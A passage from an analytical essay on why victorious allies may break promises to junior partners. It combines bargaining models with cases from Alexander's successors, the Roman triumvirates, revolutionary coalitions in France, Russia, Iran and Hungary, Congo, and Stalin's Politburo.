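These figures assume a single payment. If the victor had promised 25 out of 100 every year, cheating would save it 20 a year, and v would have to be at least 20/d, or about 22 when d = 0.9. A permanent share of revenue is therefore harder to secure than a single transfer, provided the victor cannot easily take the transfer back.

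Victory usually lowers v, because the junior was mostly helping against an enemy who is now beaten. A new enemy can raise it again. But v includes only the help the junior would withdraw if the victor cheated it. A junior that depends on the victor for protection may have to keep helping anyway, and then v is close to zero however useful the junior is.

Repeated dealings also fail to protect a partner who can be killed off. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on the threat of later retaliation, because a dead victim cannot retaliate. A victor that can take over an ally's land and soldiers may not even lose the ally's help by eliminating it.

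### Whether a declaration helps

In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) tested the effect of promises in a laboratory. Two allied players competed against a third for a prize of 450, and the more effort a side paid for, the more likely it was to win. If the allies won, each chose between splitting the prize equally, for 225 each, and fighting over it. In theory, a fight would leave each with 112.5 on average, after the cost of fighting, so players who cared only about money would never choose it.

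In one version of the experiment, the allies had to declare publicly, before facing the third player, whether they intended to share peacefully. Most said they did, but allies who made these declarations were no less likely to fight each other. Allies fought more often when the peaceful division was unequal, and those who expected a fight put less effort into beating their common opponent. The two allies were equally strong in any fight with each other, so the experiment is better evidence that declarations alone don't stop allies from fighting than that stronger allies cheat weaker ones.

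### Ways to make a promise hold

Payment in advance works if the leading ally has something to give before victory and the junior can keep it afterwards. The enemy usually still holds the spoils, so the payment may have to be money or arms. Arms can also protect later payments. If they raise the junior's chance of winning a fight from 10 to 30 per cent, resistance is worth 25 and the victor gains nothing by cheating. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" similarly, arguing that a state that gained territory let others make matching gains so that they had less reason to attack it. For the leading ally, the risk is that a junior that has already been paid may leave the war early.

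*Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith 2021) shows that advance concessions can fail if the coming shift in power is too large and too fast. Its example is the negotiation over German unification in 1990. The Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO in return for concessions that included substantial loans. Limits on NATO troops and the timetable for withdrawing Soviet forces also helped make the bargain possible. The Soviet Union was an adversary, but an ally about to lose its usefulness has the same need to receive concessions before the change. A sudden, total victory is the hardest case, because the junior partner loses most of its leverage at once.

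A hostage works if the victor values it at more than the 20 it would save by cheating, and believes that the junior would respond by harming or keeping the hostage. The junior has to hold the hostage until it receives its payment. Occupied ground can serve the same purpose. If the junior already holds the land it was promised, the victor has to attack in order to cheat, rather than simply withhold the land. Ground that helps defend the rest of the junior's territory is especially valuable. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union. Fearon says one of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust Stalin not to use the advantage to press for more. The refusal led to the Winter War, so holding on to ground can also lead to an attack.

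An outside guarantor can solve the problem if it is strong enough to impose a loss of more than 20 on a victor that cheats, and still has a reason to act after the war. The second condition is harder to meet because the guarantor is also making a promise. The Oneida had a federal treaty, but the federal government did not enforce it against New York.

Reputation can protect a junior partner if the victor expects to need other allies later. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models a ruler who faces a new challenger from time to time and needs captains to fight for him. If each captain knows only about his own dealings with the ruler, a ruler who cheats one captain loses only that captain's support. The ruler can then credibly promise to pay only a limited number of captains, and Myerson proves that he would be better off if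 he could commit to keeping more.

A ruler can commit to paying his captains by gathering them in a court, where they learn how he treats each of them. If he cheats one, they all withdraw their support, and the next challenger overthrows him. Suppose he collects 100 a year, owes his captains 25 of it, wins half his battles with them and none without them, and discounts future income at 10 per cent a year. If challengers come every five years on average, his position is worth 375 if he pays and 333 if he cheats everyone. If they come every twenty years, it is worth 600 if he pays and 667 if he cheats. The court can therefore restrain a ruler who expects another fight soon, but not one whose victory has left him with few challengers.

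Allies outside a court may know less about one another. Reputation protects a small ally only if the victor's future partners hear how the victor treated it and expect the same for themselves. They may instead decide that the ally was a special case.

Institutions can limit a victor more directly by giving the junior a veto or command of troops. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state and so strengthen potential challengers. A seat on a council that the victor can ignore would not be enough. The victor may also gain from real limits. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power*, limiting its own power let the English Crown borrow more at lower cost.

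### Why a junior might join anyway

A junior that expects its partner to cheat may still prefer that partner to the enemy. Suppose the coalition has an 80 per cent chance of winning with the junior's help and a 50 per cent chance without it. An enemy victory would cost the junior 20, and joining the war would cost it 6. It expects to get only 5 if the coalition wins, whether or not it helped. On average, it would lose 7.5 by staying out and 6 by joining. It therefore joins to make an enemy victory less likely, although it does not believe the promise of 25.

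If taking part cost the junior 8 instead of 6, it would stay out, and the leading ally would be worse off too. Leaving aside its own war costs, the leading ally would then have a 50 per cent chance of keeping 95, for an average of 47.5. If the junior believed its promise, the leading ally would have an 80 per cent chance of keeping 75, for an average of 60. A leading ally may therefore want to bind itself before the war is won, even though it would rather be free of the promise afterwards.

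The junior may also value the money and arms it receives during the war, or have no more trustworthy patron to turn to.

### Victors who keep their word

One objection is that victors often keep their promises. The model predicts this when v stays high or other allies are watching, because the victor would then lose more than it gained by cheating. To avoid circular reasoning, the evidence that v was high has to come from before the promise was kept. Such evidence includes whether the victor faced another enemy and whether the junior partner could have taken its help elsewhere.

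Some victors probably pay even when v is low and no other ally is watching, out of honour or because 20 units don't seem worth a quarrel. People do not always behave as selfishly as these calculations assume. In an earlier experiment, *Brothers in Arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath found that allies free-rode on one another much less than the theory predicts, but that this solidarity may fade quickly once the outside enemy is gone.

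An incentive to break a bargain doesn't show how often anyone acts on it. A new alliance threatens its target with a large loss of power, which by Fearon's reasoning could give the target reason to attack before the alliance takes effect. Yet Benson and Smith surveyed wars between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence that any began this way. One reason they give is that an alliance may take effect before its target can attack. A junior partner may likewise see that its leverage is about to disappear but have too little time to use it, especially if the enemy collapses suddenly.

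## Alexander's successors and the Roman triumvirates

Alexander the Great died in Babylon in 323 BC, leaving no heir old enough to rule. His generals divided his empire's provinces among themselves and fought over them for the next forty years. Historians call these men and their heirs the Diadochi, from the Greek word for "successors". Many of the winners of one war survived to fight in the next, so historians can trace what each ally received and how long he kept it.

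| Target | Main opponents | What happened among the winners |
|---|---|---|
| Perdiccas, died 321 or 320 BC | Antipater, Craterus, Ptolemy, Antigonus | Antigonus grew strongest and drove out Seleucus |
| Antigonus, died 301 BC | Seleucus, Lysimachus, Cassander, Ptolemy | Seleucus and Ptolemy quarrelled over Coele-Syria; Pleistarchus lost Cilicia |
| Demetrius, overthrown about 288 BC | Lysimachus, Ptolemy, Seleucus, Pyrrhus | Lysimachus drove Pyrrhus out of Macedonia |
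| Lysimachus, died 281 BC | Seleucus | A guest of Seleucus murdered him |

### The coalition against Perdiccas

After Alexander's death, Perdiccas commanded the royal army and governed on behalf of Alexander's half-brother and infant son, two kings who were unable to rule. His opponents sealed their alliance with marriages. According to *Diadochi 2*, a history of the first war among Alexander's successors, Antipater, who governed Macedonia, gave one daughter to the general Craterus and another to Ptolemy, the governor of Egypt. A third, once promised to Perdiccas, married Lysimachus, the governor of Thrace.

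According to Diodorus Siculus's *Library of History*, Perdiccas attacked Egypt because he distrusted Ptolemy's growing power. He lost more than 2,000 men trying to cross the Nile, and some of his own officers stabbed him to death. Craterus, one of the coalition's leaders, had just died in Asia Minor fighting Eumenes, a general loyal to Perdiccas. Craterus's partners therefore never had a chance to discard him.

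The winners met at Triparadeisus in Syria, where Antipater redistributed the provinces. Antigenes, who had led the attack on Perdiccas, received Susiana, and Seleucus received Babylonia. Ptolemy kept Egypt because nobody could remove him. Antigonus kept his provinces in Asia Minor and took command of the royal army, with orders to finish the war against Eumenes. Antipater attached his son Cassander to the command to watch Antigonus.

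Antigonus defeated Eumenes, took over his troops and later killed him. By then Antigonus was stronger than any other commander in Asia. According to Appian's *The Syrian Wars*, Seleucus gave him a magnificent welcome in Babylon, but then punished a governor without consulting him. Antigonus demanded an account of Seleucus's money and possessions, and Seleucus, who was much weaker, fled to Ptolemy. This is a clear case of shedding, and Seleucus went on to become the chief organiser of the next coalition.

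### Ipsus and the spoils

Ptolemy, Lysimachus and Cassander joined Seleucus against Antigonus. They demanded that Antigonus share his new lands and money with them and with the governors who had lost their provinces. Appian attributes the alliance mainly to envy of how much Antigonus held, while Diodorus says each ally feared for himself and felt little goodwill towards the others. Ptolemy had good reason to be afraid. *Diadochi 5* points out that he could not have kept Egypt independent against a united Asia.

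The allies did not always stay united. In a letter included in Columbia University's *The Successors of Alexander*, Antigonus describes settling with Cassander and Lysimachus, after which Ptolemy also asked for a truce, but the war resumed. Seleucus had meanwhile recovered Babylon with 1,000 infantry and 300 cavalry borrowed from Ptolemy, and had built a large kingdom in the east.

The armies met in 301 BC at Ipsus, in Asia Minor. Plutarch's *Life of Demetrius* gives Antigonus more than 70,000 infantry and 10,000 cavalry, against 64,000 infantry and 10,500 cavalry for the allies, who also had far more elephants. So Antigonus roughly matched all the forces the allies brought to the battle. Plutarch thought Antigonus could have kept his supremacy by making a few small concessions. Similarly, a player in Acemoglu and colleagues' model survives by giving up some of his power before the contest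 begins, although Plutarch was making a point about pride.

During the battle, Antigonus's son Demetrius chased the enemy cavalry too far and left his father's infantry exposed. Seleucus rode around the infantry without charging, to give them a chance to change sides, and many did. Antigonus died on the field, and the victors divided his kingdom. According to *From Issus to the Death of Seleucus*, Seleucus and Lysimachus gained the most territory.

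Seleucus's share included Coele-Syria, the southern part of Syria, but Ptolemy had already occupied its cities. Ptolemy complained that Seleucus, his friend, had accepted land that Ptolemy already held, and that the other kings had given him nothing although he had been their partner in the war. Seleucus answered that those who had won the battle at Ipsus, where Ptolemy had sent no troops, were entitled to decide who got the spoils. But he said that for the sake of their friendship he would leave the matter alone for now and decide later how to treat friends who took too much.

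Ptolemy had contributed less than the others, and the kings disputed what they had promised one another, so it is hard to say that he was cheated. He kept Coele-Syria because his garrisons were there and Seleucus would have had to attack a friend to get it. The two men never fought over the region. Polybius, in *The Histories*, records a war over it between their descendants that began around the time Hannibal set out for Italy, more than eighty years after Ipsus.

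Pleistarchus, Cassander's brother and a weaker member of the winning side, did worse. He had received Cilicia, on the southern coast of Asia Minor. Soon afterwards Lysimachus arranged marriages with Ptolemy's family, and Seleucus decided he needed an ally too. He chose Demetrius, who had survived Ipsus with a strong fleet, and asked to marry his daughter. On his way to bring her to Seleucus, Demetrius landed in Cilicia. Pleistarchus went to Seleucus to protest against the landings and Seleucus's separate alliance with Demetrius, whom Plutarch calls "the common enemy".

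Demetrius responded by carrying off 1,200 talents from the treasury at Quinda, and after meeting Seleucus he took the whole province of Cilicia. He sent his wife Phila to her brother Cassander to counter Pleistarchus's complaints. According to Plutarch, Seleucus then tried to buy Cilicia from Demetrius. Pleistarchus lost his share to Demetrius, a defeated enemy whose help Seleucus, the strongest victor, now valued more than his. Pleistarchus seems to have ruled in Caria later, so the loss did not end his career.

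### From Demetrius to the last two companions

In 294 BC, Demetrius killed one of Cassander's sons, who had asked for his help, and became king of Macedonia. He then prepared to win back his father's empire with nearly 110,000 soldiers and 500 ships. Plutarch says nobody had had such a force since Alexander. Seleucus, Ptolemy and Lysimachus formed a league against him and persuaded Pyrrhus, the king of Epirus in north-western Greece, to break his truce with Demetrius and invade. Demetrius's soldiers deserted to Pyrrhus, who took over their camp without a fight. Lysimachus claimed the victory had been a joint effort, and he and Pyrrhus divided Macedonia.

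Their agreement lasted only as long as Demetrius remained dangerous. He crossed to Asia with his remaining troops, and Seleucus eventually captured him. According to Plutarch's *Life of Pyrrhus*, Lysimachus then felt secure and immediately marched against Pyrrhus. Lysimachus seized Pyrrhus's supplies and persuaded leading Macedonians to abandon their foreign king. Pyrrhus withdrew to Epirus and lost his half of the kingdom. Pausanias, a Greek travel writer of the second century AD, adds that Pyrrhus had once helped Lysimachus when Demetrius almost drove Lysimachus out of Thrace.

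This episode fits the claim about junior partners better than any other in these wars. Lysimachus, the stronger ally, attacked Pyrrhus as soon as he no longer needed his help. However, the evidence that one led to the other is largely Plutarch's account of how Lysimachus felt, written nearly four centuries later. Plutarch also says that the two kings had been quarrelling since shortly after they divided the kingdom.

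Seleucus now feared his neighbour Lysimachus, and had even refused his help against Demetrius. The final war began after Lysimachus consented to the murder of his son Agathocles, whose widow fled to Seleucus and asked for revenge. Seleucus defeated and killed Lysimachus in 281 BC at Corupedion, near Sardis, according to Ellopos' *History of Ancient Greece*. He then crossed into Europe with a guest, Ptolemy's son Ptolemy Keraunos, who had lost his claim to the Egyptian throne. Appian reports that Keraunos stabbed Seleucus from behind.

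### Did the weak go first?

The coalitions usually formed against the strongest man. Perdiccas had the royal army, Antigonus could fight several kings at once, and Demetrius was assembling the largest force in a generation. Lysimachus is a doubtful case because Seleucus already ruled more territory. Ptolemy joined the first three coalitions, and *The Heritage of Alexander* describes him as someone who would oppose whoever held central power. These wars are strong evidence against the claim that victorious allies join together to remove their weakest member.

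But between the great wars, weaker men lost what they had received. Antigonus drove Seleucus out of Babylon, Demetrius took Cilicia from Pleistarchus, and Lysimachus took half of Macedonia from Pyrrhus. Each time the stronger man acted alone because he didn't need a coalition. Several kings had to combine to defeat Antigonus, but Demetrius could take Cilicia by himself, and the other kings didn't intervene. After Ipsus, a junior partner did lose his share before any of the leading victors fell.

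Laomedon, who received Syria at Triparadeisus, fits the same pattern. Appian says that Ptolemy offered to buy Syria from him for a large sum, and captured him when he refused. But Diodorus does not say that Laomedon had fought against Perdiccas, so he may simply have been a weak neighbour.

None of these defeats removed the loser for good. Seleucus came back to found the largest of the kingdoms, Pyrrhus still had Epirus, and Demetrius's family recovered and ruled Macedonia until the Romans conquered it. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that a player who is removed never returns, which was untrue here. After 280 BC, three large kingdoms remained, in Macedonia, Egypt and Asia. This fits their model, in which three players can often restrain one another, but a single case cannot show that mutual restraint was the reason three remained.

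The ancient evidence is biased and incomplete. Diodorus relied mainly on Hieronymus of Cardia, who served Eumenes, then Demetrius and his family. According to the introduction to a modern edition of Diodorus, his treatment of those men reflects Hieronymus's sympathies, while his passages about Ptolemy reflect another source's flattery. His continuous narrative also breaks off just before Ipsus, so our knowledge of how the spoils were divided depends on fragments and biographers. Historians and biographers alike were interested in kings, so other minor allies may have lost their shares, or kept them in peace, without anyone recording it.

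### Crassus

The two Roman triumvirates were smaller groups, each with three leading members. Pompey, Crassus and Julius Caesar formed the First Triumvirate around 60 BC as a private agreement to overcome their opponents in the Senate. Pompey was Rome's most celebrated general and Crassus one of its richest men. Caesar gained a consulship and then a long command in Gaul.

Crassus died in 53 BC while invading the Parthian empire. His partners did not discard him, so his death is not evidence that winning coalitions shed members. It does help to test Acemoglu and colleagues' prediction that two unequal partners are unstable once the third has gone, because it left only Caesar and Pompey, who went to war in 49 BC.

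Plutarch proposed much the same mechanism in his life of Pompey, saying that fear of Crassus had kept Pompey and Caesar on fair terms. There are other explanations for the war. Julia, who was Pompey's wife and Caesar's daughter, had died in 54 BC, which broke a family tie between the two men. Caesar's enemies in the Senate were also courting Pompey, and Caesar risked prosecution if he gave up his command. Crassus's death may have made war more likely, but these disputes would have existed even if he had lived. It was also unclear in advance whether Pompey or Caesar was stronger, so the winner would have been hard to predict from the model.

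### Lepidus

The Second Triumvirate began in 43 BC as a legal office with powers over the whole state. Its members were Mark Antony, Caesar's heir Octavian, and Marcus Lepidus, who had commanded armies in southern Gaul and Spain. Their main enemies were Brutus and Cassius, who had killed Caesar and now held the eastern provinces.

Lepidus began with a respectable share, Spain and the part of Gaul next to it. But he agreed to stay in Italy while the others fought. Appian's *Civil Wars* reports that he kept only three of his legions and gave seven to his partners. This meant he gave up much of his bargaining power before the war was won. Antony and Octavian defeated Brutus and Cassius at Philippi in 42 BC and redistributed the provinces without him. Antony took Gaul. Octavian took Spain, according to *Apollo and Dionysus*, from the podcast The History of Rome.

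They justified this by accusing Lepidus of dealing secretly with Sextus Pompey, Pompey's son, who controlled Sicily and had a powerful fleet. According to Appian, they agreed to compensate Lepidus if the charge proved false, and he eventually received Africa. The accusation may have been true, but it also suited the two stronger partners, who had just won a war and took most of Lepidus's share while leaving him in office. The model in which partners eliminate one another does not rule this out, because a partner can survive with a very small share.

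In 36 BC, Octavian and Lepidus both invaded Sicily. After Octavian's admiral Agrippa destroyed Sextus's fleet, Lepidus accepted the surrender of Sextus's troops at Messana and added them to his own. This gave him about as many legions as Octavian, who had 21 on the island according to Appian. Lepidus then claimed Sicily for himself.

Octavian sent agents to talk to Lepidus's soldiers and then rode into their camp. Lepidus's guards drove him out, but the troops soon defected to Octavian in groups, and Lepidus had to beg for mercy. Octavian removed him from the triumvirate and confined him to Circeii, on the coast south of Rome, but spared his life and let him remain Pontifex Maximus, the chief priest of Rome, until he died more than twenty years later.

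Lepidus was hardly a junior partner in number of legions when he fell. He was weak because his men would not fight for him, and counting his troops could not have shown that beforehand. The same thing had happened to Demetrius in Macedonia and to Antigonus at Ipsus. Models that give each player a fixed amount of power leave this out. When soldiers can choose their commander, a small difference in reputation or pay may be enough to make a commander's power collapse completely.

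It is also unclear who betrayed whom. The ancient summary of Livy says that Lepidus came as if to support Octavian and then made war on him. Cassius Dio, writing in the third century AD, gives more of Lepidus's side. In his account, Lepidus expected to be an equal and resented being treated as a subordinate. Lepidus had already lost two provinces, and he may well have used a moment of strength to recover something. If so, Octavian's earlier failure to give him a fair share led to the quarrel that ended his power.

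Most surviving accounts were written under Octavian or his successors. Velleius Paterculus, an officer under Octavian's successor Tiberius, wrote that Lepidus had done "nothing to deserve" his power, as quoted in Weapons and Warfare. *The Fall of Lepidus*, a modern account, says that later traditions focused mainly on Octavian and Antony, but that the low opinion of Lepidus in those traditions may be partly true.

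### The two who remained

Octavian and Antony went to war within about five years of Lepidus's fall. Octavian won at Actium in 31 BC, and Antony killed himself the following year. Both triumvirates therefore ended as the model predicts, with a war between the last two members. Antony's behaviour in 36 BC fits the model less well. He had reason to protect Lepidus, because any troops Lepidus lost would probably go to Octavian, but he did nothing to save him.

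One possible reason is that Antony was far away, fighting the Parthians, and Lepidus's army dissolved too quickly for anyone to intervene. Another is that Lepidus had been too weak for too long to seem worth protecting. His fall still changed the balance between the others. Octavian took all of his troops and provinces, not the proportional share he would get in Egorov and Sonin's version of the model. According to Plutarch's life of Antony, Antony later complained about this, and Octavian replied that he would share his gains when Antony shared Armenia, which Antony had conquered.

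Lepidus's presence had not always kept the peace either. In 40 BC, while he was still a triumvir, Antony and Octavian nearly went to war at Brundisium in southern Italy, and their soldiers did more than he did to restrain them. Appian says that the soldiers, many of whom had served together, pressed Antony and Octavian to make terms. The two men agreed, and Antony married Octavian's sister.

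## Revolutionary allies and Stalin's partners in the Politburo

The parties that make a revolution together may agree on little except that the old government must go. Unlike Antony and Octavian, they rarely have soldiers who once served together. Once that government has fallen, the radicals, who want to remake society, have to decide what to do about the moderates who helped them.

### Moderates in four revolutions

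| Moderate partner | What it supplied | When the radicals needed it less | How it lost power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girondins, France | Ministers, speakers and support in the provinces | Spring 1793, when the radicals could call on armed Parisians | Armed crowds forced the assembly to arrest its leaders |
| Left Socialist Revolutionaries, Russia | A following among the peasants | Spring 1918, when the Bolsheviks began taking grain by force | It left the government, then rose against it and lost |
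| Mehdi Bazargan, Iran | Experienced ministers and contacts with the army and the West | By late 1979, when the clergy had their own courts and militia | He resigned |
| Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, Iran | Votes from outside the clergy's following | By mid-1981, when the clergy's party controlled parliament | Parliament impeached him |
| Tudeh (Communist) party, Iran | Support against liberals and rival left-wing groups | By early 1983, after those groups' defeat | The government arrested its leaders and banned it |
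| Smallholders, Hungary | An election victory and a government the West would deal with | After the peace treaty of February 1947 | Arrests, expulsions and forced exile |

The Girondins were a loose group of deputies in the National Convention, which abolished the French monarchy in 1792. Many had belonged to the same Jacobin Club as their rivals, the Montagnards, and at first they dominated the ministries. In the spring of 1793 the war with Austria went badly, and Dumouriez, a general the Girondins had backed, defected. The Montagnards turned to the militants of Paris for support. On 2 June armed Parisians surrounded the Convention with cannon until it agreed to arrest 29 Girondin deputies, and 21 Girondins were guillotined that October. Several leaders of the Paris militants were also guillotined in March 1794.

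The Girondins were hardly junior partners, since they had held the leading posts. The timing also fits Riker's account poorly, because the coalition broke up while the danger was growing. The king was dead, but foreign armies were advancing and part of western France was in revolt.

The Left Socialist Revolutionaries joined Lenin's government in December 1917. They had a following in the countryside, where the Bolsheviks had almost no organisation. In March 1918 they left the cabinet in protest at the peace treaty with Germany. On 6 July two of their members killed the German ambassador, hoping to restart the war, and the party's troops seized the head of the Bolshevik secret police. The Bolsheviks put the rising down within two days and arrested the party's delegates at the national congress of soviets.

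So this party gave up its ministries voluntarily and attacked first. It might have lost its place anyway, because it opposed the armed detachments that the Bolsheviks had begun sending to seize grain. Civil war was beginning and the cities needed peasant grain more than ever, but the Bolsheviks had found a way to get it without the partner that had helped to supply it.

In Iran, the radicals removed their allies one after another. Ayatollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the revolution, made Bazargan prime minister in February 1979. Bazargan's ministers could run the state but did not control the new Revolutionary Guard. He resigned in November, two days after students seized the American embassy. Bani-Sadr, an economist, won about three-quarters of the vote for president in January 1980. Parliament impeached him in June 1981, while Iraq still occupied Iranian territory. The Tudeh supported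 Khomeini against both men, and against the Mojahedin-e-Khalq, an armed left-wing Islamic group. The government turned on the Tudeh in February 1983. By then it had crushed the Mojahedin inside Iran and fallen out with the Soviet Union, the Tudeh's patron.

The Tudeh helped destroy the people who might have had reason to object to its removal. In the three-player model where B protects C out of fear of A, a partner with more foresight would have held back. But the Tudeh was small and had few guns, so it probably could not have saved anyone.

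Hungary was different because a foreign army occupied the country. The Smallholders won 57 per cent of the vote in November 1945 and the Communists 17, but Soviet commanders insisted on a coalition, and the Communists soon controlled the interior ministry and the police. In March 1946 the Communists and their allies pressed the Smallholders to expel about twenty of their own deputies. Soviet troops arrested Béla Kovács, the Smallholders' general secretary, on 25 February 1947, two weeks after Hungary signed its peace treaty with the Allies. Prime Minister Ferenc Nagy resigned that spring while in Switzerland, in return for his small son being allowed to join him. The Smallholders won about 15 per cent in the August election, and by 1948 what remained of the party followed the Communists' lead.

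This case fits the claim about junior partners best, if we measure strength by control of force rather than votes. The Smallholders helped make the government respectable while the treaty was pending, and the worst blows came soon after it was signed. But the pressure had started a year earlier, and the worsening quarrel between Moscow and the West could also explain the timing.

In all four countries the radicals, or their patron, had armed men whom the moderates could not match. That explains the outcomes better than the defeat of a common enemy, since three of the four coalitions broke up during a war or at the start of one. These cases are famous, so we cannot use them to estimate how often moderates fall.

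### Partners who were kept

The Chinese Communists won their civil war in 1949 with the backing of several small parties, made up mainly of professionals and intellectuals. They rewarded these allies with prominent posts. Three of the six vice-chairmen of the new central government came from outside the Communist Party. In 1957 the Communists invited criticism and then punished many who offered it, including two ministers from the China Democratic League. The League and seven other small parties still exist. They accept Communist leadership and send delegates to an advisory assembly.

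These parties had no troops and no independent base, so the Communists gave up little by keeping them, and their presence let the Communists claim to lead a united nation. Counting coalition members would give eight survivors, although none of them can influence who governs.

Mexico's revolutionaries eventually shared power more widely, but their first alliance did not last. Pancho Villa, Emiliano Zapata and Venustiano Carranza drove out General Victoriano Huerta in 1914. Villa and Zapata then fought Carranza, and all three had died violently by 1923. In 1929, after an assassin killed the president-elect, Plutarco Elías Calles brought the surviving generals and regional bosses into a single party. Lázaro Cárdenas added organised workers and peasants in the 1930s, and the party held the presidency under various names until 2000.

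The weaker members received real benefits. Cárdenas redistributed about 18 million hectares of land. He also needed their support, which helped him break with Calles, whom he exiled in 1936. Because presidents could not be re-elected, a faction that lost one contest could hope to do better in the next. Yet the unions and peasant leagues lost much of their independence, and Mexico reached this settlement only after most of the original victors had killed one another.

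### Research on revolutions and civil wars

Many revolutionary governments have been stable, despite their reputation for destroying their own leaders. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, compared all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that those born in violent social revolution were especially durable. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives their average life as nearly 40 years, against 15 for other authoritarian governments. In related work, members of the same team identified 20 revolutionary regimes since 1900, of which 71 per cent lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of the others.

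Their explanation is that radical policies provoke a violent reaction, and that fighting it off leaves the regime with a united leadership, a loyal army and few organised rivals. Civil or foreign war followed 17 of the 20 revolutions. They also argue that leadership purges are less common than people suppose, noting that Cuba and Vietnam had none.

This helps to explain why the moderates in France, Russia and Iran fell in wartime. An outside threat can hold the inner leadership together while giving it an excuse and the means to crush allied parties outside that leadership. So the research is evidence against the idea that revolutionary leaders usually turn on one another, but it doesn't suggest that their junior partners are safe. It also measures unity by whether senior figures defect to the opposition, so a party that kills some of its leaders can still count as united if nobody leaves.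 Its definition of revolution requires a radical transformation of society, which tends to exclude revolutions in which the moderates kept control.

In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), Fotini Christia traced how groups changed sides in Afghanistan and Bosnia, then tested her argument on 53 civil wars with more than two parties. Relative power explained who allied with whom better than shared religion or ethnicity did. Armed groups wanted to be on the winning side, but in a coalition small enough to leave them a good share. The weaker ones also worried that a dominant ally would cheat them after victory, so they had reason to change sides when one coalition grew too strong. If she is right, many junior partners leave before their allies can discard them, and a study of only victorious coalitions will miss them.

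Congolese rebels backed by Rwanda and other states crossed more than 1,500 kilometres in seven months to overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, according to Hurst Publishers' description of *Why Comrades Go to War* (2017), a book by Philip Roessler and Harry Verhoeven. The rebels' leader, Laurent-Désiré Kabila, became president in May 1997. In July 1998 he expelled his Rwandan allies and all other foreign forces. African Arguments' *Africa’s Great War Internal Dynamics* calls this a hasty move to catch the Rwandans off guard. The war that followed drew in nine governments.

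Roessler and Verhoeven interviewed hundreds of participants. In *When Comrades Go to War*, a summary of their research, they describe former comrades who had no strong institutions for settling disputes or dividing the spoils. Rwanda was partly responsible for this. *Winning the War, Losing the Peace* explains that Rwanda's ruling party, the RPF, had backed a weak rebel movement built around one man because it could control such a movement more easily while it hunted the perpetrators of the 1994 genocide. Chemouni (2018), in *Book Review*, finds the argument compelling but doubts that the allies needed ideology to bring them together, since Rwanda's fears for its own security were probably the immediate cause of the first war.

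In this case the client threw out the patron. Kabila had come to power with Rwandan soldiers, but as president of a large country he had a choice of allies that he had not had as a rebel. When Rwanda attacked, Angola and Zimbabwe sent troops to save him. Because the study covers only one alliance, which failed, it cannot show whether better institutions would have saved that alliance or whether others with equally weak institutions have lasted.

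### Stalin's three alliances

The Politburo was the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. It had seven full members in 1923, when Lenin was too ill to work. By the end of 1930, Joseph Stalin was the only one of the seven still on it.

Stalin's first partners were Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who led the party in Petrograd (soon renamed Leningrad) and Moscow. They feared Leon Trotsky, the organiser of the Red Army, far more than they feared Stalin, and many people thought Zinoviev was the most senior of the three partners. Trotsky gave up command of the armed forces in January 1925, and the trio fell apart that year. At the party congress in December, Kamenev openly opposed Stalin's leadership, and he and Zinoviev lost the main vote by 559 to 65.

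By then Stalin had the support of Nikolai Bukharin, who wanted to let peasants farm and trade for profit. Alexei Rykov, the head of the government, and Mikhail Tomsky, the head of the trade unions, took the same side. Zinoviev and Kamenev made peace with Trotsky in 1926, but all three had lost their Politburo seats by the end of October. In 1928 Stalin began seizing grain from the peasants, and Bukharin objected. That July he secretly visited Kamenev, whom he had helped to defeat, and warned him that Stalin would destroy them all. Bukharin's group had three of the Politburo's nine votes. He had hoped for two more, but both went to Stalin, and Bukharin lost his seat in November 1929.

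In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, Zinoviev and Kamenev should have hesitated to weaken Trotsky if they expected to face Stalin next, and Bukharin should have hesitated to help against them. None of the three held back in time. They may have been short-sighted, but a simpler explanation is that they misjudged who was strong. As general secretary, Stalin influenced appointments throughout the party, a power that was easy to overlook in 1923. That power grew, and in January 1926 he was able to bring his supporters Vyacheslav Molotov and Kliment Voroshilov into the Politburo as full members. Stalin replaced strong partners with dependent ones rather than shrinking the ruling group, which is closer to selectorate theory than to Riker's prediction.

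Policy mattered as well. After defeating the left, Stalin adopted the rapid industrialisation it had favoured, which suggests that principle was not his main reason for fighting it. But his quarrel with Bukharin over the peasants was more than a pretext, because he pressed on with collective farming after Bukharin's defeat, causing a famine that killed millions.

Loyalty to the party also weakened the losers. Trotsky accepted his exclusion from the leading group when he might still have challenged it, partly because he dreaded splitting the party while it faced hostile foreign powers. The outside enemy discouraged him from defending himself, although such an enemy is supposed to protect useful allies.

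### Five members of the Politburo

Acemoglu and colleagues count 40 members appointed to the Politburo between 1919 and 1952, of whom only 12 survived through 1952. Of the 28 who died, 17 were executed by decision of the Politburo, more than four in ten of everyone appointed.

Many of Stalin's victims had already lost their Politburo seats. Bukharin was executed in 1938, more than eight years after leaving the Politburo, so his death was not part of a new division of power among its members. A decision issued in the Politburo's name also may not have involved a real vote. According to *Stalin as Prime Minister* (2019), the Politburo met seven or eight times a month on average in 1930 but never more than once a month by 1936. Small informal groups of leaders made decisions that were then issued in its name. Baturo and Olar caution more generally that researchers notice dramatic removals more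 readily than ordinary reshuffles, and that elite politics in dictatorships is often mundane and non-violent.

To interpret the killings, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a Politburo of five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and, for Stalin, 20. The total is 42, so a group needs more than 21 to remove the others, and Stalin cannot do it alone. The other four have 22 together and could remove Stalin, but the member with 10 refuses to take part because the other three would then have 12 between them and could remove him. Stalin cannot find partners for a smaller purge either. Removing even the member with 3 would leave Stalin with 20 of the remaining 39, enough to eliminate the rest, so all five stay.

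The arrangement is fragile. If the member with a power of 3 dies of natural causes, the other three have 19 against Stalin's 20, and he can remove them all. If Stalin dies, the remaining members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and the three weakest combine against the strongest.

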